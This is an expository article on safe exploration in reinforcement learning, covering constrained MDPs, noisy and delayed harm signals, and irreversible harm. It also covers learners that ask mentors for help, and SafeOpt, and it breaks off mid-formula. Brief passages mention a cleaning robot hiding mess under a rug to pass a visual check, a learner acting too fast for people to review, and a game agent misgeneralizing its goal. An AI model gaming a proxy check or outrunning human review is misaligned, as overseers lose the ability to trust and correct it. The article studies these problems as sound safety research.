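# Learning which actions cause harm when harm signals arrive only after acting

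## Why trial and error causes the harm it is meant to teach

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, observes the results, and comes to favour the actions that turned out well. Engineers have used it to train programs that play games, steer robots and run the cooling of data centres, and more recently to fine-tune language models. Part of the method, called exploration, is trying actions that may turn out badly. In a video game, a bad trial loses some points. On a real machine, or with real people, it can do damage, and the learner discovers that an action is harmful only by taking it. Safe exploration is the study of how to learn under those conditions.

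A heavy penalty for harm does little for a learner that cannot yet tell which actions bring the penalty. However strong its incentive to avoid harm, the learner can find out from its own experience that an action is harmful only by taking that action and incurring the penalty. Any earlier warning has to come from another source.

### The learning problem in symbols

The standard description is the constrained Markov decision process, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take as the common frame for the field. At each step t the learner is in some situation, or state, sₜ and picks an action aₜ. The world then moves to a new state with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which depends only on the present state and action (the "Markov" part). The learner receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ), a number for how well the task is going, and separately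 a cost c(sₜ, aₜ), a number for harm. The observation of that cost is the harm signal; the technical literature calls it a cost or constraint signal. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The task is to

maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where each sum runs over the steps of one attempt, or episode, E is the average over many episodes under the policy π, and d is the limit. In words: do the job as well as possible, using only ways of acting whose average harm per episode stays at or below d.

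For a delivery drone, the state might include its position, the wind and the battery charge. The reward is the number of parcels delivered, and the cost is 1 whenever the drone touches a building and 0 otherwise. An action or state that breaks the limit is a violation, even if the drone's sensors don't register it.

When harm and reward are combined into a single score, a learner can make up for a collision by delivering faster. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that a separate limit on harm prevents this trade-off.

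The designer usually supplies d, but the learner does not know P and often does not know c, so it cannot work out beforehand which policies respect the limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, conclude that without further assumptions, a learner cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it at least once. In some problems, d is also unknown. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, consider tasks such as driving, where people can recognise an alarming manoeuvre but cannot write a formula for it. In such tasks, the learner has to infer both the cost and the limit from people's judgements of recorded runs.

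### Three difficulties with the harm signal

The harm signal comes only after the action, and it is noisy and delayed. These are separate problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

Even when a harm signal is perfectly accurate and arrives immediately after the action, a record without harm does not show that the action is safe. If an action has a fixed, unknown probability p of doing harm, the chance of taking it n times without incident is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the harm rate after n harmless trials, known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the rule for n above 30 and urged surgeons to use it, as some were claiming zero mortality for their series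 of keyhole operations. Fifty operations without a complication are still compatible with a complication rate of about 6%.

Bounding the rate of harm at 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 harmless trials. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 trials causes harm three times on average, and the learner has only about a one-in-twenty chance of completing it without causing harm. This calculation covers only one action under constant conditions. A learner with 100 unrelated actions needs 300,000 trials for the same assurance about each, because a safe record with one action is no evidence about the others.

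When the data contain no harmful events, the estimated risk of harm depends heavily on the starting assumptions. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, different supposedly neutral starting beliefs can give conflicting advice in Bayesian statistics, where the analyst states beliefs before seeing data. A deliberately cautious 95% bound can also backfire when used in a further decision. The paper recommends putting all the available information into the starting belief.

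Harm signals can also be wrong. The false-negative rate of an alarm or screen is the share of harmful actions it misses, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Suppose 1% of actions do harm, and an alarm catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 actions, it would flag 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be real. A learner that believes every alarm will give up dozens of good actions, and one that ignores the alarms will repeat the bad ones. If a second reading had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, about 77% of the actions flagged twice would be harmful. Two readings from one faulty sensor don't meet that condition, because their errors are not independent.

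Noise also makes the rule of three unusable, because the rule requires a run of trials with no alarms, and 3,000 harmless trials would set off this alarm about 150 times.

Estimates of harm can also be consistently too low. Li and colleagues point out that accidents tend to cascade, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position afterwards, so a few runs cause enormous harm. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model for learning from people's comparisons, captures the order of the runs but tends to underestimate those extremes. Suppose 95 runs have a harm score of 0 and 5 have a score of 100, for an average of 5. If the model ranks every run correctly but estimates the bad ones at 20, the estimated average is 1, and an unsafe policy passes as safe under a limit of 2.

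The third difficulty is delay, the time between an action and the arrival of its harm signal. Suppose a lender grants 50 loans a day, and the first repayment on each is due after 28 days. By the time the lender sees the first outcome, it has made 1,400 loans. These are pending outcomes, actions whose harm signals have not yet arrived. If 1% of the loans do harm, 14 borrowers are already in trouble while the record shows none. An analyst who mistook the 1,400 loans for harmless ones could use the rule of three to report a harm rate below about 0.2%, even though no trial is complete. Stopping new loans on the day of the first bad report would not help people who have already borrowed.

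Control engineers face a small-scale version of this problem in machines with slow sensors or networks. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, describes the basic case, in which the learner acts at time t on the state as it was τ steps earlier. Training that ignores the lag often leads to oscillation and unsafe exploration. A common fix is to include recent states and actions in what the learner treats as its current state. That works when delays are short and bounded, but the input grows with the delay. For the lender, the list of recent actions would have 1,400 entries, and it would show which loans are outstanding but not how any of them will end.

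### What "safe" can mean

Wachi and colleagues list seven ways to write a safety constraint. For most purposes, these can be grouped into three goals, and a guarantee for one goal can be useless to someone who needs another.

| Goal | In symbols | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| A budget of average harm | E[Σ c] ≤ d | Rare disasters among many quiet episodes |
| A limit kept at every step, with high probability | P(any violation) ≤ δ | A violation, of any size, with probability up to δ |
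| No violation at all | P(any violation) = 0 | No violations, if the model of the world is right |

The average budget, the constraint in the formula above, is the most popular in practice, partly because the mathematics of reward also applies to it. It suits harm that adds up. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone's energy use. A brief surge is tolerable as long as the battery doesn't run out, so a limit on every instant would be needlessly strict. The budget is a poor fit for harm concentrated in a few episodes, because a policy that causes 100 units of harm in one episode out of 100, and none in the rest, still meets an average limit of 1 unit per episode.

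Many algorithms for the average budget also stay within it only once they have finished learning. A common design penalizes harm and adjusts the penalty between episodes, raising it after an episode that exceeded the limit and lowering it after one that stayed well under. The algorithm thus learns how large the penalty should be by violating the limit. Müller and colleagues show that the learner can swing back and forth across the limit indefinitely. The usual performance measure, regret (how much worse the learner does than a chosen comparison, here the best safe policy), does not reflect this because episodes under the limit offset those over it. If the limit is 10 and the episodes alternate between 15 and 5, the excesses sum to zero. Their example is a vehicle that hits a wall in one episode and drives overcautiously in the next.

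They propose counting only the excesses, and prove that a modified algorithm keeps this stricter total growing no faster than K^0.93 over K episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The resulting bound on the share of seriously unsafe episodes shrinks slowly, as K^−0.07, so a thousandfold increase in episodes lowers it by only about 38%. In their simulations, the modified algorithm did better than the bound, while the unmodified version kept violating the limit. Among the algorithms in Wachi and colleagues' table that learn by live interaction under an average budget, only DOPE has a safety guarantee that holds during training.

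When a limit must hold at every step, the relevant risk is the chance of violating it at least once. A bound δ on that chance is much weaker if it applies to each episode rather than to the whole of learning. With a 1% chance of violation per episode, the chance of at least one violation over 100 independent episodes is 63%.

Because this goal is hard to optimise directly, researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and flying robots, does this by assigning a penalty of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe step in an episode of T + 1 steps. The penalties add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so keeping the average total at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps,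 and therefore the probability of any violation, at or below δ. This holds exactly when later steps count as much as earlier ones, and almost exactly when they count slightly less. However, it makes the learner more cautious than the goal requires. If a violation typically lasts 50 steps, a δ of 1% forces its probability down to about 0.02%, which rules out policies that would have been acceptable.

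The strictest goal allows no violation, including during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets this standard, but Wendl and colleagues object that its method, MASE, relies on an emergency stop that the learner can use in any state. A drone in mid-air has no such action. The phrase "zero violation" can also mean something weaker. Kitamura and colleagues use it for a guarantee that, with high probability, every policy the learner runs meets the limit on average over its episode, so a single unlucky flight can still drain the battery.

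### Harm with no way back

All three goals get harder to interpret when harm is irreversible. A harm is reversible if some course of action leads from the damaged state back to the learner's earlier state. Most theory of exploration assumes that all harm is reversible. This assumption is called ergodicity, which Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) explain in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* as the property that any state can eventually be reached from any other under a suitable policy. They add that most physical systems are not ergodic, because the systems would break before much exploration had taken place.

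Training in episodes hides the lasting effect of a crash. After each attempt, someone or the simulator returns the learner to a fresh starting state, so a crash becomes one bad result in an average. Suppose a drone crashes on 1% of its flights and earns one unit for each flight it completes. If it is reset after every crash, it earns about 990 units over 1,000 flights. Without resets, its expected total is about 99 units, because it usually crashes long before its thousandth flight. The policy and its average per flight are the same in both cases.

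Irreversible harm also changes what counts as a safe action, because a harmless step may lead to a place with no harmless exit. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) reports simulations of a rover on terrain with a crater and a hill. One version of the learner checked that each move was safe but not that it had a route back. It soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target and stopped exploring. The full method checked both conditions and covered more than 80% of the area the rover could safely reach. So the safe set, meaning the actions or states the learner currently has grounds to treat as safe, must include a safe route back.

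Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a learner guaranteed to eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate must keep trying everything, over and over, unless it is already assured of near-perfect reward forever. If opportunities for self-destruction keep coming up, each with at least some fixed chance ε of destroying the learner, its chance of surviving n of them is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. With probability 1, then, the learner either destroys itself or becomes unable to. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent so confined has also lost most of its other powers. The learner can still meet the definition of optimality, which compares it only with the best policy from its present position, because nearly every policy is equally good once it is destroyed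 or incapacitated.

The theorem concerns the infinite long run and does not specify when the disaster will happen. It also sets a very demanding goal, which is for the learner to succeed in every computable world, with none ruled out beforehand. The theorem does not apply if the designer can rule some worlds out or accepts less than optimal performance. These limits are a fair reason not to read it as a forecast, but they also show that the way to avoid the disaster is through knowledge the learner did not get by exploring.

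### A short history of safe exploration

García and Fernández (2015) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a learner in a high-risk environment cannot avoid every bad outcome without some outside knowledge, because random exploration has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. Theorists have since proved versions of this claim. The idea that a program might take advice instead of finding everything out for itself goes back to John McCarthy in 1959, and work on learners that ask a teacher for help when unsure of their next action followed in the 1990s. Such work had no common name for a long time. García and Fernández gathered it into one subfield and divided it into methods that change what the learner optimises, for instance by penalising variable results, and methods that change how it explores.

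A year later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included safe exploration in a short list of research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They gave the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. Very little prior knowledge is needed to choose the book. They observed that engineers at the time mostly hard-coded ways to avoid dangers, for example by having a robot helicopter climb automatically when it came too close to the ground. This works as long as the designers can list everything that might go wrong, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could do so for a system running a power grid.

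Ten years later, part of the gap has closed. Wendl and colleagues prove that their algorithms are safe throughout learning and run versions of them on real robots, as do Vignola, Lee and colleagues in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But according to Wendl and colleagues, methods with guarantees still often struggle with complex tasks, while methods that scale typically fail to keep the learner safe as it learns.

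### Where a warning could come from

If experience of an action comes too late to prevent harm, the learner needs some other reason to think the action safe or dangerous. Four sources can supply one, but for each we need to explain why it should be right about an action nobody has tried.

Prior knowledge is whatever the designer knows or assumes before the first trial. It often includes a baseline policy, which is a way of acting that people already trust as acceptably safe, and a limit on how much risk can differ between similar actions. With both, a learner can start from the baseline and gradually try actions that are less like it. Vignola and colleagues state that no policy can be certified as safe without assumptions of this kind. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the assumption, and it fails if risk jumps where the designer assumed it would change gradually. García and Fernández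 add that a good start is not enough, since later exploration leads to states that the initial knowledge doesn't cover.

Simulation lets the learner make its mistakes in a model. Engineers may write the model themselves, or they may use a learned simulator, which is trained on recorded experience to predict what would follow an action. If the record contains nothing like a new action, the prediction may be wrong, and safety depends on how wrong it can be. Wendl and colleagues assume a known bound on the gap between simulator and reality, and require the fallback policy to be safe in every world within that bound. Someone still has to supply the bound, and a cautious guess leaves the learner little freedom to explore.

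In pre-screening, a person, or a classifier standing in for one, judges a proposed action before the learner carries it out. A similar approach gives the learner a mentor, a person or system it can ask what to do in the present situation. People can be right about untried actions because they bring experience from elsewhere. But the screener may not understand what the action would do, and Amodei and colleagues warned that a learner may propose too many actions for people to check, or act too fast for them to judge. The learner then has to decide for itself which actions are risky enough to refer, and it needs something safe to do while it waits.

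A proxy signal is a measurement used in place of the harm signal because it arrives earlier or is easier to obtain. The learner usually still has to take the action to get it, but learns the result sooner, which leaves fewer outcomes pending and gives a chance to stop before the harm is complete. Relying on a proxy to judge a new action means assuming that a correlation observed with old actions still holds. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose owner has no time for a thorough inspection and looks for visible dirt instead. This check works well unless the robot hides the mess under the rug.

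## A learner that can ask a mentor but never sees the risk

A learner with a mentor can ask what to do before it acts, so it can learn without causing harm. But a mentor's time is limited, and a learner that asks every time saves none of it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether a learner can ask less and less often and still be about as safe as its mentor. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic car.

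Plaut and colleagues' model runs for T rounds. In round t, the learner observes a situation xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The mentor's action then counts as the learner's. The round's payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ), between 0 and 1, is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe if none has happened before. The learner never observes this payoff. As Plaut and colleagues point out, people find out whether a catastrophe happened, and sometimes that one nearly did, but not how likely it was.

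This learner therefore doesn't use a harm signal. It would behave the same way if the signal were noisy or arrived a month late, like the lender's first repayments, because everything it knows comes from the mentor's answers. The mentor must already know what is safe, perhaps from other people's accidents.

### Why the chances multiply

The learner's chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs, because it has to get through every round. With a chance of 0.999 per round, its chance of lasting 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the risk in each round has to be about 1 in 100,000.

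In online learning, a system learns round by round while its results already count. The theory usually adds up the payoffs, and the goal is for average regret per round to approach zero as the run gets longer. That goal is too weak here. Suppose the mentor runs no risk and the learner runs a risk of 1/√T in each of T rounds. The learner's average regret falls from 0.1 over 100 rounds to 0.01 over 10,000. But its chance of surviving the whole run also falls, from about 1 in 38,000 to practically zero, because the extra rounds outweigh the smaller risk in each.

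Plaut and colleagues instead define regret as

R_T = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

where πᵐ is the mentor's policy and each product runs over all T rounds. The first product is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout, and the second is the learner's. If these are 99% and 97%, the regret is 0.02. As T grows, the expected regret has to approach zero, and so does the share of rounds in which the learner asks. The total risk can be smaller over a longer run because the learner knows T beforehand and sets its caution accordingly.

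### Carrying an answer over to a similar situation

A learner that asks only sometimes must reuse old answers in new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works when the situations are alike, a condition they call local generalization. For some number L, any two situations x and x′ and every round,

|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. The left side is the difference it makes, in situation x, to use the mentor's answer for x′ in place of the answer for x.

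*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. Suppose L is 0.01 per millimetre and the mentor has said to leave the 3 mm spot alone. Leaving the 3.1 mm spot alone as well lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001. For a 9 mm spot the limit is 0.06, so the learner should ask again.

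The condition is hardest to meet where the mentor's answer changes. If the mentor leaves spots under 3 mm alone and orders a biopsy for larger ones, both answers must be almost equally safe for spots close to 3 mm. If the danger jumps at that size, the condition fails for any description that treats size as a simple length. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues reply that a better description would place spots just under 3 mm far from spots just over it. The learner doesn't need to know that description, or L, as long as it can find out how far the present situation is from the nearest relevant earlier one. But those distances have to be right where the danger jumps, because a mistake would be worst there.

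Some such condition is necessary. The 2024 paper includes a proof that if any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, a learner whose questions become rare cannot reliably avoid a fatal mistake, even when the mentor follows a simple rule. Engineers who tune machines without a mentor rely on a similar limit on how fast risk can change.

### Why rare questions can fail

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that questions the mentor in a share of rounds approaching zero, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1. A regret of 1 means the learner is certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the situations arrive independently and at random, and even if the learner knows L and the whole list of situations in advance.

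The proof constructs a mentor whose answers are as hard as possible to generalize from. Each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. The range is split into equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each. The right action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the edges of the section, but its payoff dips towards the middle as steeply as L allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right one can change from section to section without breaking local generalization. The mentor's answer in one section then gives no evidence about which action is right in any other.

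With L = 1, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 2,000 sections, at least 1,000 sections never receive a question. About half of all rounds fall in those sections, where the learner can only guess, so it chooses wrongly about 250,000 times. Wrong choices carry an average risk of 1 in 8,000. The learner's chance of getting through the run is about e⁻³¹, less than one in a trillion, while the mentor's is 100%.

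There must be more sections than questions, or the learner could ask about every section. But with too many sections, the dips become too shallow to matter. With one section per round, for example, even a learner that was wrong every time would have at least a 61% chance of survival. If questions become rare relative to rounds, a long enough run has a suitable number of sections between these extremes.

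This mentor follows a rule with thousands of arbitrary switches, and the rule becomes more intricate as the run gets longer. Few real mentors behave like that. The theorem therefore gives a reason to make some assumption about the mentor's policy, but it doesn't show how a learner would do with an ordinary mentor.

### When the learner asks and when it acts

In the positive result, the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is simple by one of two measures.

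The VC dimension of a policy class is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, suppose each policy in the class treats a patient if their reading is above some threshold. A threshold can be chosen to give either answer for one patient, but with two patients, no threshold treats only the one with the lower reading, so the VC dimension is 1.

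The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner, if the opponent picks each situation in turn and some policy in the class fits all the answers. It is infinite for thresholds, because the opponent can always present the midpoint of the range where the threshold might still lie and declare the learner's guess wrong.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm works if the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are also "smooth", which means that, for some number σ, no region comes up more than 1/σ times as often as it would if all situations were equally likely. This prevents an opponent from choosing exact points. With σ = 0.1, a region that makes up 1% of the possibilities can come up at most 10% of the time.

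The algorithm proceeds as follows.

1. Before the first round, it replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy the same weight.
2. In each round, with a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor whatever the situation is. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. If it has not asked, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
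4. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If even this one is too far away, it asks, does what the mentor does, and stores the answer.
5. If the earlier situation is close enough, it acts alone.

Suppose the chosen policy proposes to send a patient home. The learner then needs a nearby scan for which the mentor also sent the patient home, because one for which the mentor ordered a biopsy does not support that action.

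The random questions in step 2 limit how often the learner departs from the mentor's choice, since policies that disagree with the mentor lose weight. The check in step 4 limits the loss from each departure. The regret is at most the number of departures multiplied by the largest loss from a single departure. If n features describe each situation, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

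For situations with a single feature, Plaut and colleagues give another algorithm, whose bounds have explicit constants. It divides the feature's range into narrow intervals, asks the mentor once in each interval it visits, and repeats that answer there. After it has used an interval a certain number of times, it splits the interval in two and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. With L = 1, a range from 0 to 1, a million rounds and 10,000 starting intervals, if the mentor's answer switches at a single threshold, the learner asks at most 50,000 times and its chance of survival is at most 4 percentage points below the mentor's. If a coin toss instead set the mentor's answer in each of 100,000 sections of the range, a learner with the same 50,000 questions could have a survival chance of about 54%, compared with the mentor's 100%.

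More features make the problem much harder. Ignoring constants, the main algorithm asks the mentor in about 10% of a million rounds with one feature, and in about 72% with ten. With ten features, reaching 10% would take 10⁴² rounds. The algorithm also requires heavy computation. With one feature, a million rounds and a VC dimension of 3, the bound on the length of the list in step 1 is about 7 × 10¹⁶ policies.

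### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model scores the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. If a robot drives into a ditch and then does what the mentor would do there, it loses nothing further for being in the ditch. The payoff must therefore already count driving into the ditch as a catastrophe.

The 2025 paper removes this limitation. Actions now lead to new states, some of which have no way back. Nobody resets the learner, and it must earn reward as well as survive. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which is which. Regret now compares the learner's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start, so a learner in Hell falls further behind a mentor in Heaven every round.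 The learner in Hell would count as optimal under the standard in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem, which evaluates a learner only from its present position.

In this setting, low average regret is a meaningful goal again, because an irreversible mistake reduces reward for the rest of the run. If the learner has a 5% chance of falling into Hell during the first tenth of the run, its average regret is at least 4.5% of the difference in reward between Heaven and Hell. So if average regret approaches zero, the chance of falling into Hell early must also approach zero.

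The proof has three steps. The first takes an ordinary online learner, which normally sees the right answer after every round, and lets it learn only from a random sample of rounds in which it asks the mentor. The second adds the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, so that the learner avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. The third leaves the algorithm unchanged and uses the fact that the learner never sees payoffs. Its behaviour therefore cannot depend on them, and the guarantee holds simultaneously for every set of payoffs that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving to particular states, and show that the learner must end up in states about as good as the mentor's.

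Total regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so regret per round and questions per round go to zero, though slowly. With ten features and a million rounds, the learner now asks a question in about 53% of rounds, again ignoring constants. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and the algorithm as not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with recorded examples would help, since the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space with questions.

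### Learners that weigh possible worlds

Earlier proofs used a Bayesian learner, which starts with a weighted list of possible worlds and updates the weights as it observes more. It asks for help when an action is safe in some of the still-plausible worlds but unsafe in others. This learner doesn't need a measure of similarity, but its list has to contain the true world.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, begins with two worlds. In one, action a earns 1 in every round, while action b leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, a and b are swapped. No learner can do well in both worlds without help, so Kosoy adds an advisor. In every state, the advisor must avoid actions that lead into a trap and must take the best long-run action with at least some small probability. This requirement is weaker than that of an earlier version of the approach, which, according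 to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, required the best action to be the advisor's most likely choice.

Each hypothesis in Kosoy's algorithm pairs a possible world with a description of how the advisor would act in it. The learner picks a hypothesis at random according to the weights and follows the best policy for that world for a while. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in this situation. If one does, the learner lets the advisor choose. In the example above, one question is enough to tell the two worlds apart. If the advisor takes a, the learner rules out the world in which a is the trap, because the advisor never enters traps.

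The learner can end up performing much better than its advisor. It can approach the best possible reward even if the advisor finds the best move only one time in a hundred, as long as the advisor never makes a ruinous one. It also asks few questions. Their number grows roughly as the fourth root of the time horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long requires about ten times as many. But Kosoy proves this only for a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses, and the bound on regret grows faster than the length of the list.

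*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, which can include every world a computer could simulate. The learner considers the most plausible worlds that together make up a share β of its belief, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the highest worst-case value across them. It asks the mentor when a world and a model of the mentor, both drawn at random from its beliefs, suggest that the mentor would do clearly better. It also asks when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the learner does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks goes to zero.

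Their safety theorem covers catastrophes that nobody has defined. For any event that has never happened, there is a possible world identical to the true one except that, once the event occurs, all reward stops forever. No observation made before the event can tell these two worlds apart. A sufficiently pessimistic learner therefore keeps the doomed world in its set and sees nothing to gain from causing the event. The chance that it is ever the first to cause it is at most 1 − β divided by the weight that it initially gave the doomed world. (The event must not be too complex to compute.)

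That weight may be tiny. If it is one in a million, keeping the chance below 1% requires a β of 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner could first watch the mentor act for a long time, which would raise the weight. But the theorem applies to new events whether they are good or disastrous, so a very pessimistic learner is also reluctant to do anything good for the first time. In a post with the same title as the paper, Cohen accepted that a more pessimistic learner needs more observations before it starts acting, and was unsure how useful the learner would then be.

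A Bayesian learner's beliefs are impossible to compute in practice if its list of possible worlds is broad enough to be sure of containing the true one, and a shorter list may omit it. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods for this reason. They still have to assume that their class of policies contains the mentor's, which can also be wrong. But this assumption is about the mentor rather than the world, and a designer can at least observe the mentor's behaviour before the learner starts.

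### What the mentor has to supply

In Plaut and colleagues' two papers, low regret means only that the learner does about as well as its mentor. A mentor with a 99.99% chance of staying safe in each round has a 37% chance of staying safe through 10,000 rounds, and a learner that matches this has no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no almost perfectly safe mentor exists, it may be better to abandon the application. The mentor also has to be safe in situations that only the learner would get into, where humans may have little experience.

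A mentor can show a learner what to do more easily than judge what the learner proposes. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor who could be trusted never to stumble into a disastrous sequence of actions may still fail to recognise it, because it is too complicated. So a learner that copies demonstrations needs less from people than one that invents plans and sends them for approval.

All four papers assume that the mentor answers in time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in the two seconds a person might need to respond. The models count questions but include no penalty for delay. They also leave out mentors who become less attentive after many requests, which is a practical concern with coding agents.

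The learner's ability to recognize unfamiliar situations may be the weakest point. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 algorithm needs exact distances between states, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built such a detector.

### Asking for help in video games

The four papers contain proofs but no experiments. The closest experimental test is in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which Plaut co-wrote. It used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test, it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to jump over it and continue to the right-hand wall. The mentor was a second program, trained on the test levels, that supplied an action whenever the agent asked.

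Trinh and colleagues tried several rules for when to ask, using 1,000 test levels. Five of them had the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take. All five did better than never asking, but the agent mostly asked when it reached the wall, after it had missed the coin. In a game with irreversible harm, that would have been too late. Rules based on how unusual the scene looked did somewhat better. But asking at random moments clearly beat the five rules based on uncertainty and roughly equalled the best of the others. They suspect that random questions helped because more of them came early in the level.

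To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two further rules directly on the test levels, which a real designer could not do. Both did far better than the rest. The rule that worked from the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other worked from the agent's internal representation and asked more often when the coin was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were. They conclude that the agent's representation probably did not include the coin, since running right had always been enough to earn the reward. An agent like this would measure a small distance between a normal level and one with a misplaced coin, so the check for unfamiliar situations would let it act alone.

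In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent trained without the expert and was tested on unfamiliar tasks. No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of a rule trained directly on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the simple kinds of rule the methods considered. The experts in both studies were programs, which answered immediately and did not tire.

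## Tuning a machine from a known safe starting point

An engineer tuning a machine often has no mentor to ask, because nobody knows the best settings. But the engineer usually has one setting that works, perhaps badly, and gets a measurement after every trial. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that starts from such a setting and works outwards. They intended it for problems such as medical treatment, where every setting tried must keep the patient comfortable, and tested it on film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

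In this problem, an unknown function f gives each setting x a score f(x), and a trial returns that score plus noise. A setting is safe if its score is at least a threshold h. The learner has to find a high-scoring setting without ever trying one that scores below h.

The score is therefore both the reward and the harm signal, and it arrives straight after the trial. Under the rule of three, a harmless trial counted only as one more trial without an accident. Here, because the score is graded, a harmless trial also shows how far the setting was from the threshold, so the learner can tell that it is getting close before it crosses. To use that information, it needs to know how quickly the score can change from one setting to the next.

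### Predicting the score of an untried setting

A Gaussian process is a method for predicting a whole curve from a few noisy points on it. Before any trial, it assigns each setting a bell curve of possible scores. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the scores at two settings are correlated, and this correlation is usually strong for nearby settings and close to zero for distant ones. After each trial, a standard formula updates the mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) of the bell curve at every setting x.

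With a single trial, the formula is short. Suppose every score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 beforehand, the trial gives a reading y with noise variance s², and ρ is the correlation between the tested setting and some other one. At that other setting,

μ = ρy / (1 + s²) and σ² = 1 − ρ² / (1 + s²)

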